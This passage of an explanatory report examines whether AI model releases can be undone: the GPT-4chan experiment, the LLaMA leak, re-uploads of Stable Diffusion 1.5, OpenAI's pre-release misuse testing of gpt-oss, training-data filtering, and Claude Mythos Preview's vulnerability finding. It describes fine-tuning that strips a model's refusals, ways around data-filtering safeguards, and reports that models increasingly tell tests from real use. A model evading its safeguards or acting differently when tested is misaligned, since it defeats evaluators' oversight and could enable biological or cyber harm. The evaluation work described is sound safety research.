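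Kilcher's best reply is that people on /pol/ choose to read such material and expect bots. He may be right that regular posters hardly noticed the difference. But choosing to read a hateful forum is different from agreeing to be in an experiment. Van de Poel's conditions require that subjects know about the experiment and can withdraw from it, and that no other reasonable method would do. The posters did not know about the experiment, so they could not withdraw. The people the posts insulted had no say either.

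Researchers sometimes justify deceiving their subjects when a review board has approved the study and the question is important enough. Kilcher had no approval from a review board, and he could have tested the quality of the model's writing on volunteers, as the Cornell researchers did when they showed GPT-2's news stories to survey respondents. He had considered writing a scientific paper but dropped the idea. What he could learn was too minor, and too easy to learn in other ways, to justify experimenting on people without their consent.

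The clearest harm on record came from the controversy over GPT-4chan rather than from the model's output. After Oakden-Rayner criticised the project, strangers sent her transphobic and other hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned.

### How LLaMA escaped

Meta was more cautious with LLaMA, a language model in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. On 24 February 2023 it invited researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry to apply for access. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta reviewed applications case by case and allowed only non-commercial research, partly to prevent misuse. But approved applicants received the weights themselves, which they could copy.

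About a week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a link to the whole package appeared on 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, which lets people send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there was no central computer to switch off. Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that it still believed its strategy balanced responsibility and openness.

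Sharing weights with a large group is risky even if almost everyone in it is trustworthy. Suppose each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking the files. The chance of a leak would be about 0.4% for the four research institutions that studied GPT-2, but about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) for 1,000 recipients. The unilateralist's curse involves the same arithmetic. Stable Diffusion had also leaked while about a thousand researchers were trying it. A developer can avoid the problem by giving outside researchers access through a hosted service, though this limits what they can do with the model.

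On 20 March, a contractor acting for Meta asked GitHub, a code-sharing site, to remove a project called llama-dl (Meta, 2023). Meta claimed copyright in LLaMA and accused the project of hosting the model or helping people download it. Other users had made many copies of the project, and Meta alleged that most of these also infringed its rights, so GitHub applied the request to the whole network of 403 repositories. In *Legal issue(s)*, osanseviero announced on behalf of Hugging Face staff that Meta had asked the site to remove another user's project. Delangue also warned users not to upload the weights.

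Takedown requests worked well against companies that could receive and handle a legal notice. One notice removed hundreds of pages from GitHub. But people were also sharing the model's files by torrent, where Meta had no company to notify, and they had been sharing them for more than two weeks by the time Meta wrote to GitHub.

For a short time, hardware also limited who could use LLaMA. gHacks' *Brace for impact* quotes a man who had the smallest version running by 4 March, using about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, which is more than most home computers have. A weight usually takes up two bytes, so the smallest version's 7 billion weights need 14 gigabytes just to store, and the largest version's 65 billion need 130. Programmers can compress each weight to half a byte, with some loss of quality, reducing these figures to 3.5 and 32.5 gigabytes. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov,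 without Meta's involvement, released llama.cpp, free software for running such models locally. As a result, most people with an ordinary laptop could soon run the smallest LLaMA.

### Meta's policy after the leak

On 6 June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have expected LLaMA to spread widely because it was released with so few protections, and they warned of fraud, spam, malware and harassment. They asked how the company had assessed the risks before the release. The letter was mainly about possible misuse. It would have been very hard to trace a particular fraud to a leaked copy.

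Six weeks later, on 18 July, Meta published a successor for anyone to download (*Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, 2023). The company had gone from approving each researcher to general release, including for most commercial uses, in less than five months. It is hard to say how much the leak contributed. Once LLaMA was on file-sharing networks, withholding a somewhat better model protected the public less than it would have in February, but Meta also had commercial reasons to want outside developers to build on its work.

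Llama 2 may even have reduced the risk from the leaked model a little. Alongside the basic model, Meta released a version trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Ordinary users had good reasons to switch, because the new model was better and legal to use. People who wanted a model without refusals could keep the old one or fine-tune the new one.

Meta has since changed course twice. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that more advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that the company would have to be careful about what it made open. Muse Spark, which replaced the Llama family on 8 April 2026, was closed. On 10 August 2026 Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and the Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open models at the time. Keeping one model closed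 and opening another is consistent if the closed one is more dangerous or more valuable, although outsiders cannot easily tell which reason was decisive. Either way, the policy applies only to new models, so closing Muse Spark did not affect the copies of Llama that people already had.

### The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stability AI had tried to have Stable Diffusion 1.5 withdrawn once before, in October 2022, the week Runway released it. It asked Hugging Face to take the model down, calling the release a leak of its intellectual property. In julien-c's *Legal issue(s)*, the public notice of that request, Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach and thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power. Stability AI then withdrew the request. Announcing that a model might disappear gives people a reason to copy it, and during the dispute one commenter joked about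 downloading the whole model and getting some popcorn.

Another commenter quoted the licence, which grants everyone a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" right to copy and distribute the model. Runway could therefore delete its own page, but it had no right to demand that law-abiding users delete their copies. Meta, by contrast, had licensed LLaMA only to approved researchers, so it could at least claim that everyone else's copies were unauthorised.

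The Stanford report on child abuse images in the model's training data came out in December 2023, and LAION took the dataset offline immediately. The model remained available for another eight months. In August 2024 David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked Runway why people could still download it, and the company removed it days later, on 29 August. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes Runway's explanation that the removal was a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. The timing suggests that Harris's question may have influenced the decision, but Runway did not say so. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, wanted all such "tainted models" withdrawn.

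An account with a single member had uploaded a copy to the same site by 7 September, nine days after Runway deleted the original. The account describes its contents as old, deprecated versions of Stable Diffusion. Another copy, Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, includes a file that its uploader describes as bit-for-bit identical to Runway's. A further copy was still available from flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* in August 2026.

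Most people seem to have switched to one replacement, which Hugging Face listed with 2.36 million downloads a month in late 2025. Other copies had far fewer downloads.

| Copy on Hugging Face | Downloads in a month |
|---|---|
| Main re-upload | 2.36 million |
| The same account's version for editing parts of an image | 476,000 |
| A copy by the user ckpt | 9,410 |
| A second-hand copy of the Comfy-Org archive, by ZXC172 | 3 |

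Hawkins and colleagues put downloads of version 1.5 at over 3 million a month in 2025, so use may have fallen by about a fifth later that year. Automated requests inflate these counts, and any fall could also be due to people moving to newer models. There is no sign that Runway's decision had much lasting effect on access.

The derivatives also survived. Two months after the removal, the Hugging Face counter on ehristoforu's *Optimized tiny Stable Diffusion v1.5* showed 602 fully fine-tuned models. People can also publish adapters, small files that change a model's output but work only with the original weights. The counter for adapters based on Runway's deleted page rose from 2,526 in February 2025, according to javismiles' *LoRA text2image fine-tuning*, to 2,601 in July, according to polytechXhf's page of the same name. Developers were therefore still adding adapters after the deletion.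 These counters don't include copies on private computers, which nobody can count.

Many of these derivatives are harmless, and their makers would have lost out if the removal had worked. For example, yuurei002's *SMART Medical LoRA* is an adapter for generating medical illustrations in the style of 235 training pictures, and yuurei002 instructs users to load the re-uploaded model. Hosting sites therefore have a reason to leave the main copy online. But people also use that copy to make sexual images of women without their consent, and those women gain nothing from its staying online.

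### What friction can do

Removing a model makes it harder to find, which deters some people, but the obstacle may be easy to get past. In the forum thread *License Agreement Error*, aki0327 wanted Stable Diffusion 1.5, found a dead page and assumed there was a problem with the licence. Someone replied with the address of the re-upload. Someone merely curious might have given up, but anyone willing to ask would have had the model the same day.

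How much a removal helps depends on who causes the harm. Suppose 1,000 people are misusing a model, 950 of them casual and 50 determined, and removal stops 90% of the casual users but none of the determined ones. The number of misusers falls to 145. If everyone does equal harm, the harm falls by 85%, but if each determined user does twenty times as much harm as a casual one, it falls by only 44%. Removal is therefore more useful against schoolchildren making fake pictures of classmates than against organised offenders, and it offers almost no protection if one capable person could cause a disaster.

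A model banned from one site can also reappear on another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users moved more than 5,000 models depicting real people to Hugging Face when Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, banned them. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the security company 10a Labs, found the same problem with language models that people had stripped of their safeguards. Users had repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times, often under separate accounts and in different formats, so deleting the original left the copies in place.

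But the same study shows that hosting sites have more influence than this suggests. Three accounts had made 52% of the 8,164 repackaged copies, and one has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. Software developers mostly used versions that someone had made easy to install. A site that acted against a few large distributors could make these models considerably harder to use, though it could not eliminate them.

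### When old models fall out of use

Hardware requirements and age can limit the use of a released model even if no one withdraws it. Hardware matters most for the largest models, which few private users can run themselves. This limit weakens as computers improve and programmers compress models, as they did in LLaMA's first two weeks.

Waiting for a released model to become outdated is less dependable. Comfy-Org calls Stable Diffusion 1.5 several generations out of date and keeps it mainly for technical purposes such as testing, yet three years after its release people were still downloading the main copy millions of times a month. An old model falls out of use only if a newer one does the same job better. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) searched for material from different versions of Stable Diffusion using the terms "nsfw", "nude" and "naked". It found at least 179,345 results for the original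 1.x series, 128 for the filtered 2.x series that Stability AI had meant people to use instead, and over 300,000 for SDXL, a later model without the same limitation. These counts do not show how many pictures depicted real people, but they suggest that users who wanted sexual images skipped the restricted model and moved on when a better unrestricted one appeared. If so, the people in the pictures are no better off when the old model becomes obsolete.

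Whether age makes a model safer also depends on the kind of harm. An old copy becomes less dangerous if people fix the weaknesses it can exploit. But a fake sexual image of a real woman can hurt her just as much if the model that made it was released four years ago.

The claim that release cannot be undone therefore holds for copies people already have. None of the three companies could make a determined user give up a copy, whereas the developer of a closed model can suspend it for everyone at once. But released models do not all stay equally available forever. A hosting site can keep a model from most casual users if it acts within hours, before many people have made copies. For a very large model, the companies that rent out computers can do much the same for years. Hugging Face took four days to act on GPT-4chan, and Runway left Stable Diffusion 1.5 online for almost two years.

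## Testing gpt-oss for biological misuse before its release in 2025

A developer that cannot withdraw a model after release has a strong reason to look for dangers beforehand. In 2025, OpenAI tested gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, by training copies of it for misuse. The aim was to estimate how capable an attacker could make the model in biology and cyberattacks. The altered copies fell short of the level OpenAI treats as high risk, and it published the weights on 5 August.

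### Twenty-five days of delay

OpenAI had planned to release the model in mid-July. On 11 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the launch to allow more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", and gave no new date. He explained that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back", Gizmodo reported. Aidan Clark, who led the research, also said that OpenAI could not retire this model later, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI released the model in two sizes 25 days after the postponement, as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*.

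Both gpt-oss models are easy to run privately. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion weights but fits on a single data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 gigabytes. Hosting companies therefore have much less control over gpt-oss than over a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

### Training the model towards misuse

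Other developers had mostly tested open-weight models by measuring how often the released version refuses dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a serious attacker would not use the released version. In their tests, the released gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained away the refusals and trained the model further in biology, it scored higher than human experts.

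OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They played this attacker, using OpenAI's training methods on the larger gpt-oss model. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They then trained one copy on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on computer security. They did not publish either copy.

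They compared the biology copy with human experts and with o3, a closed OpenAI model.

| Biology test | Against human experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about biological threats | Higher | Lower |
| Obscure practical knowledge | Below the experts' consensus answer | About equal |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Lower | Lower |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Lower | Lower |

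The copy had trouble diagnosing failed experiments. On the published protocols, every model scored below 42%, the median score of 19 scientists with doctorates. This weakness matters because an untrained person would need the most help when an experiment went wrong.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models that people could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. The biology copy was generally the strongest of the four, but on most tests at least one of the others came close to gpt-oss. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests, on which the copy scored about 3 to 5 points above the DeepSeek model.

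The security training achieved little. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the second copy scored within the margin of error of the original and slightly below o3. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. The original had never refused the security tests, so the researchers gained nothing by removing its refusals. They estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional-level ones. That many attempts would probably expose someone attacking a live system, but would be less of an obstacle for someone searching a private copy of the software for weaknesses.

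### How OpenAI decided

OpenAI asked whether either of the altered copies reached the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model is at this level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, and concluded that it would not.

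The first answer depends largely on o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a model that was generally weaker than o3 should be below High too. But o3 was close to the threshold. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and was one of the study's three outside reviewers, noted that o3 had beaten the experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. o3 scored below the experts only on the test of published protocols, so its classification, and indirectly that of gpt-oss, may have depended heavily on that one test. OpenAI responded by adding the test on unpublished protocols, and o3 scored below the experts on that test too.

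METR asked OpenAI to publish the criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance but did not disclose them, so nobody outside the company can check whether gpt-oss passed by a wide or narrow margin. This is the most serious weakness in the process, because outsiders have to trust that OpenAI did not change the thresholds after seeing the results.

The review improved the study. The three reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. But OpenAI had asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and it did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. METR says it made one cut of factual material at OpenAI's request and did not change its conclusions.

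OpenAI therefore made the decision alone, as it had with GPT-2. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel object to this and to the lack of any common standard. They write that within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards also appeared online. OpenAI had expected this and had tested a version without refusals, so the appearance of these versions did not undermine its conclusion. It would have undermined the conclusion of a developer that had tested only whether its released model refuses.

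The release had benefits to weigh against the risk. The larger model came close to o3 on a test of realistic health conversations, and OpenAI suggests it could be especially useful where people have little money or cannot send medical data abroad. But if OpenAI had misjudged the model and someone used it to make a pathogen, most of the people infected would never have heard of gpt-oss.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

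OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, takes the definition from earlier work by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues: marginal risk is how far a model increases risk beyond what is already within reach. It can be written as

*M* = *P*(harm if released) − *P*(harm if not released),

where *P* is the probability of a given harm over a given period. The idea is useful because it stops a critic from blaming a new model for something that a search engine already makes possible. It also lets a developer publish a model that sounds alarming but adds nothing.

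The second probability depends on what people could use instead, which Zhang, citing the *International AI Safety Report*, calls difficult to establish. Suppose the yearly chance of a biological catastrophe is 1% in a world with libraries and search engines but no open-weight models, 1.5% with the models already published, and 1.6% after one more release. The marginal risk of the new model is 0.1 percentage points, and all the open-weight models together add 0.6 points. The 0.1-point figure is the right one for a developer deciding whether to publish, since withholding its model would not remove the others. A government deciding whether to restrict open-weight models in general would find the 0.6-point figure more useful.

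The baseline can also move while a developer is testing. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Alibaba and Moonshot released their models partway through, and OpenAI added them to the comparison, then cited them as confirmation that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. The comparison was accurate, but the same gpt-oss would have looked like a larger step a few weeks earlier. Petropoulos and his co-authors call this standard a moving target. A developer whose model is slightly too dangerous by this measure might only have to wait until a less careful rival releases a similar one.

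A closed model is also an awkward baseline. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model by evading its safeguards. This is a reasonable upper limit on that access, but the company that runs a closed model can notice such an attacker and ban them. If developers of open-weight models treat closed models as freely available for misuse, they will underestimate how much their own releases add to the risk.

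OpenAI's comparison probably overstated how much danger gpt-oss added beyond that of other open-weight models. OpenAI did not give those models the same hostile training it gave gpt-oss, so their scores understated the harm they could do at worst. However, if OpenAI failed to find the most effective way of misusing gpt-oss, the model itself is more dangerous than the tests indicated.

### How small steps add up

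Even an accurate measure of marginal risk can lead to a bad result if every developer uses it. Suppose that the yearly chance of a catastrophe starts at 1%, and that ten developers in turn publish a model that multiplies it by 1.1. The first release adds 0.1 percentage points, which may seem acceptable, and each later developer could also truthfully say that its own model raised the risk by only a tenth. After the tenth release, the chance is 1% × 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6% a year. If it then stayed there for a decade, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 23%, compared with just under 10% at the original rate.

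Wallace and colleagues themselves advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if no single release clearly raised the risk. OpenAI's first question, about the High level, was a check on absolute risk.

There are two good replies to the example. One is that models can replace one another. An attacker needs only one good model, so ten equally capable models might raise the risk about as much as the first did. The risk compounds only if each release makes attackers more capable, for example by being slightly better or easier to use than the last. The other reply comes from the argument from learning. If people respond to each release with defences that cut the risk by 10%, each round multiplies it by 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99, and after ten rounds the yearly chance is about 0.9%, slightly lower than at the start. Defences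 would have to keep improving steadily, which is harder to count on if attackers have the advantage in biology, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claims.

A fixed ceiling on the total risk would prevent it from growing unnoticed. With a limit of 2% a year, only the first seven developers in the example could publish. But the eighth model would raise the risk by the same proportion as the seventh, so its developer would have reason to feel cheated. Developers might also hurry to release their models before rivals used up the permitted risk. A limit on how capable any open-weight model may be would avoid this, since it would apply to every developer equally.

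Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, report that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. Their framework, a joint project of the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, recommends more conservative limits for open models than for closed ones, because the developer of a closed model can reduce some of the risk through filters and access restrictions. Z.ai, which itself publishes open weights, has thus endorsed a practical form of the argument from irreversibility.

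### Whether AI helped novices in a laboratory

OpenAI defines High by what novices can do, but it tested the model by asking it questions. Researchers have to watch people work to learn whether good answers make someone capable in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off.

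The participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, without staff help. They attempted five tasks representing the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse at the tasks.

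The trial's result is also not good evidence that AI made no difference. The researchers chose the trial's size expecting success rates of roughly 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells, one of the central tasks (68.8% against 55.3% of the others), and finished about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison.

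How much a factor of 1.4 matters depends on how many people try and how much harm each success could do. If 1,000 novices attempted a task with a 5% unaided success rate, 50 would succeed without AI and about 70 with it. Twenty more successes would be welcome in an ordinary laboratory exercise, but even one more would be too many if the task were to make a weapon that could start an epidemic.

The trial also showed why a model's high test scores may not give its users practical skill. Models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not easily spot these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, possibly because some laboratory techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading. People in the AI group lost confidence in the models as the weeks passed, while those without access grew more convinced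 that AI would have helped them.

The trial offers indirect but mildly reassuring evidence about gpt-oss. Few participants completed the central tasks, even though they could use o3, which generally scored higher than the copy of gpt-oss that OpenAI had trained for biology. The trial ended on 22 August, more than two weeks after the release, so OpenAI did not have this result when it decided to release the model.

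The result is much weaker evidence about the models of 2026. Participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back. People may also have become better at using AI than these participants were after four hours of training. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case, since they did not test specialised tools or software that combines a model with automated laboratory equipment. Their trial could also have overstated the danger, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain the materials themselves.

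A trial with novices cannot settle how much a model would help trained people or state weapons programmes. Someone with a biology degree may gain more than a novice from the same model, because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help state programmes with moderate resources to develop weapons of mass destruction.

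### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

An attacker can remove refusals because the model still has the knowledge it was trained to withhold. A model that never learned the dangerous material might be much harder to misuse, and this safeguard would survive release because it would be part of the weights.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They filtered the training text in two stages. A program first searched every document for terms connected with biological threats, such as "pathogen", and let through the roughly nine in ten that contained fewer than two of them. A small AI model then classified the rest as hazardous or not. The researchers also tried a cruder version that skipped the second stage and discarded every document the word search had caught.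 Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. When they had to complete a statement without a list of possible answers, they did no better than chance. Their general abilities were not noticeably worse. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing subject by fine-tuning them on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 training steps. The safeguard held up, whereas earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had generally failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not weaken it either, so an ordinary user would be unlikely to undo it by accident.

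The filtered models had not memorised the dangerous material, but they could still use it to answer the questions when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a relevant passage. Many people now connect models to a search engine, so this is a realistic way around the safeguard. The researchers reply that if the information is easy to find, a person could look it up without the model. This is partly true, but a model that explains a difficult paper to a beginner still helps. A second technique, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, did stop it from using the passages, but fine-tuning defeated that technique. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

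The attack was also small, taking about 17 hours on two processors, whereas the attacker OpenAI imagined had at least a million dollars for computing. The filtered models are less than a tenth of the size of gpt-oss-120b, and a larger filtered model might infer more of the missing knowledge from related subjects. The experiment therefore supports filtering as a way to make misuse harder, but it does not measure how much harder misuse would be for a determined group.

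OpenAI's own filtering had less effect. The company had screened hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. When the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar closed model trained without those cuts, the two did equally well on biology tests. A plausible explanation is that most of a dataset's facts remain after half of it is removed. O'Brien and colleagues' cruder filter removed more than 8% of all documents in their main training set.

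Filtering also withholds knowledge from people who would use it well, such as vaccine researchers, who need to know much of what a weapon-maker knows. The developer of a closed model can give only trusted users access to a separate database of the missing material. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot distinguish between users, so it has to choose one level of knowledge for all of them.

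### Later techniques and old weights

OpenAI tested gpt-oss against the best misuse methods it could devise in the summer of 2025. People will be able to use better methods on the same weights for as long as copies exist. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, find that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as further training for particular tasks and giving the model more computing power while it works on an answer. Some of these techniques will probably also work on old models.

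OpenAI tested whether simple techniques could get more from the model. It had the biology copy answer the same questions many times and took the most common answer, which did not raise the scores. For cybersecurity, it tried several other techniques, none of which added more than four percentage points. These results make a sudden large gain from simple techniques less likely. But Wallace and colleagues list stronger methods they did not try, such as dividing the work among several cooperating copies of the model or training it on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI therefore describes its cybersecurity scores as likely lower bounds on what the model can do.

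Some of the later work may come from people who mean no harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own research and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI treated this case as out of scope for the review. Yet the start-up would have more biological expertise than most attackers, and anyone could download the retrained model. OpenAI's estimate of what one attacker could achieve with a fixed budget does not cover an attacker who starts with a model that a legitimate company has already retrained.

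Testing may also become less reliable as models improve. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot prove it safe. Tests are still worth running because finding a danger before release can help prevent it.

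OpenAI could repeat its study every year, applying the newest methods to the same weights. If gpt-oss then reached the High level, governments and laboratories would learn from the result what to guard against.

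## Showing what Claude Mythos Preview could do without releasing it

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find flaws in software and work out how to attack them. Anthropic did not plan to offer the model to the public. It published evidence of the model's ability but gave access only to organisations that would use it for defence. The case is a good test of whether people can learn about a danger while the model stays closed. In June Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale but had to switch it off three days later.

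### What Anthropic showed, and to whom

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use to make software do something its owner doesn't want. Mythos Preview found some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in FFmpeg, a program that processes video, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers had repaired both before Anthropic described them.

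The model was also much better than its predecessor at writing exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a test on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already patched. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had one the next morning. The ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically for it, so other developers' models will probably gain it as they improve.

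Anthropic provided access through Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got the model. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It had discussed the model with US officials, but it chose the partners itself. The project later grew by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

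### Found, reported and repaired

Anthropic said that by 22 May, it and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed in total. It also withheld most of the details because attackers could use them before people updated their software.

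More is known about open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical. Security firms working for Anthropic, and occasionally Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical. If the 62.4% rate holds for the rest, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are high or critical.

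Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public dashboard of open-source flaws of every severity. Openwall (2026), a security community site, recorded the dashboard's first figures in May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

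Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and produced about three patches a day. The share of reported flaws they had patched doubled, but the number still unpatched tripled. These figures are rough. The November count covers all Claude models, and 3,225 of the reports had gone to maintainers without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. Anthropic may also miss patches that maintainers release without a public notice.

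Companies fixed their own code faster. Customers of a separate Anthropic product, which uses the weaker Claude Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Volunteers who maintain open-source projects often lack the time to work that quickly, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. The extra work is an externality because most of these volunteers had no say in whether anyone built such a model, though it is mild compared with an attack.

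### What outsiders confirmed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, evaluated Mythos Preview in April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from initial exploration to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

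AISI's network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no staff trying to stop the intruder and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once given access, but did not conclude that it could break into well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete a second simulation. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later a newer version completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10.

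Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on the two abilities separately. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen security tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. Mythos Preview's combined score was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch considers the improvement in writing exploits clear, although it relied partly on results that Anthropic and other developers published about their own models.

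Epoch was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at finding flaws. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record in May was 262% above its 2025 level. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than the earlier tools.

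Some of Anthropic's claims therefore have good outside support, particularly those about exploits. The figure of 10,000 serious vulnerabilities is less well supported, and even if it is accurate, it doesn't show how many only Mythos Preview could have found.

### The preparation window

When a new ability first appears in a closed model, people have some time before an open-weight model matches it. During that time, they know roughly what is coming, and the developer can still restrict who uses the closed model. Governments and companies can use that time to repair software, train staff and plan for attacks. Once an open-weight model catches up, attackers can run it on their own machines.

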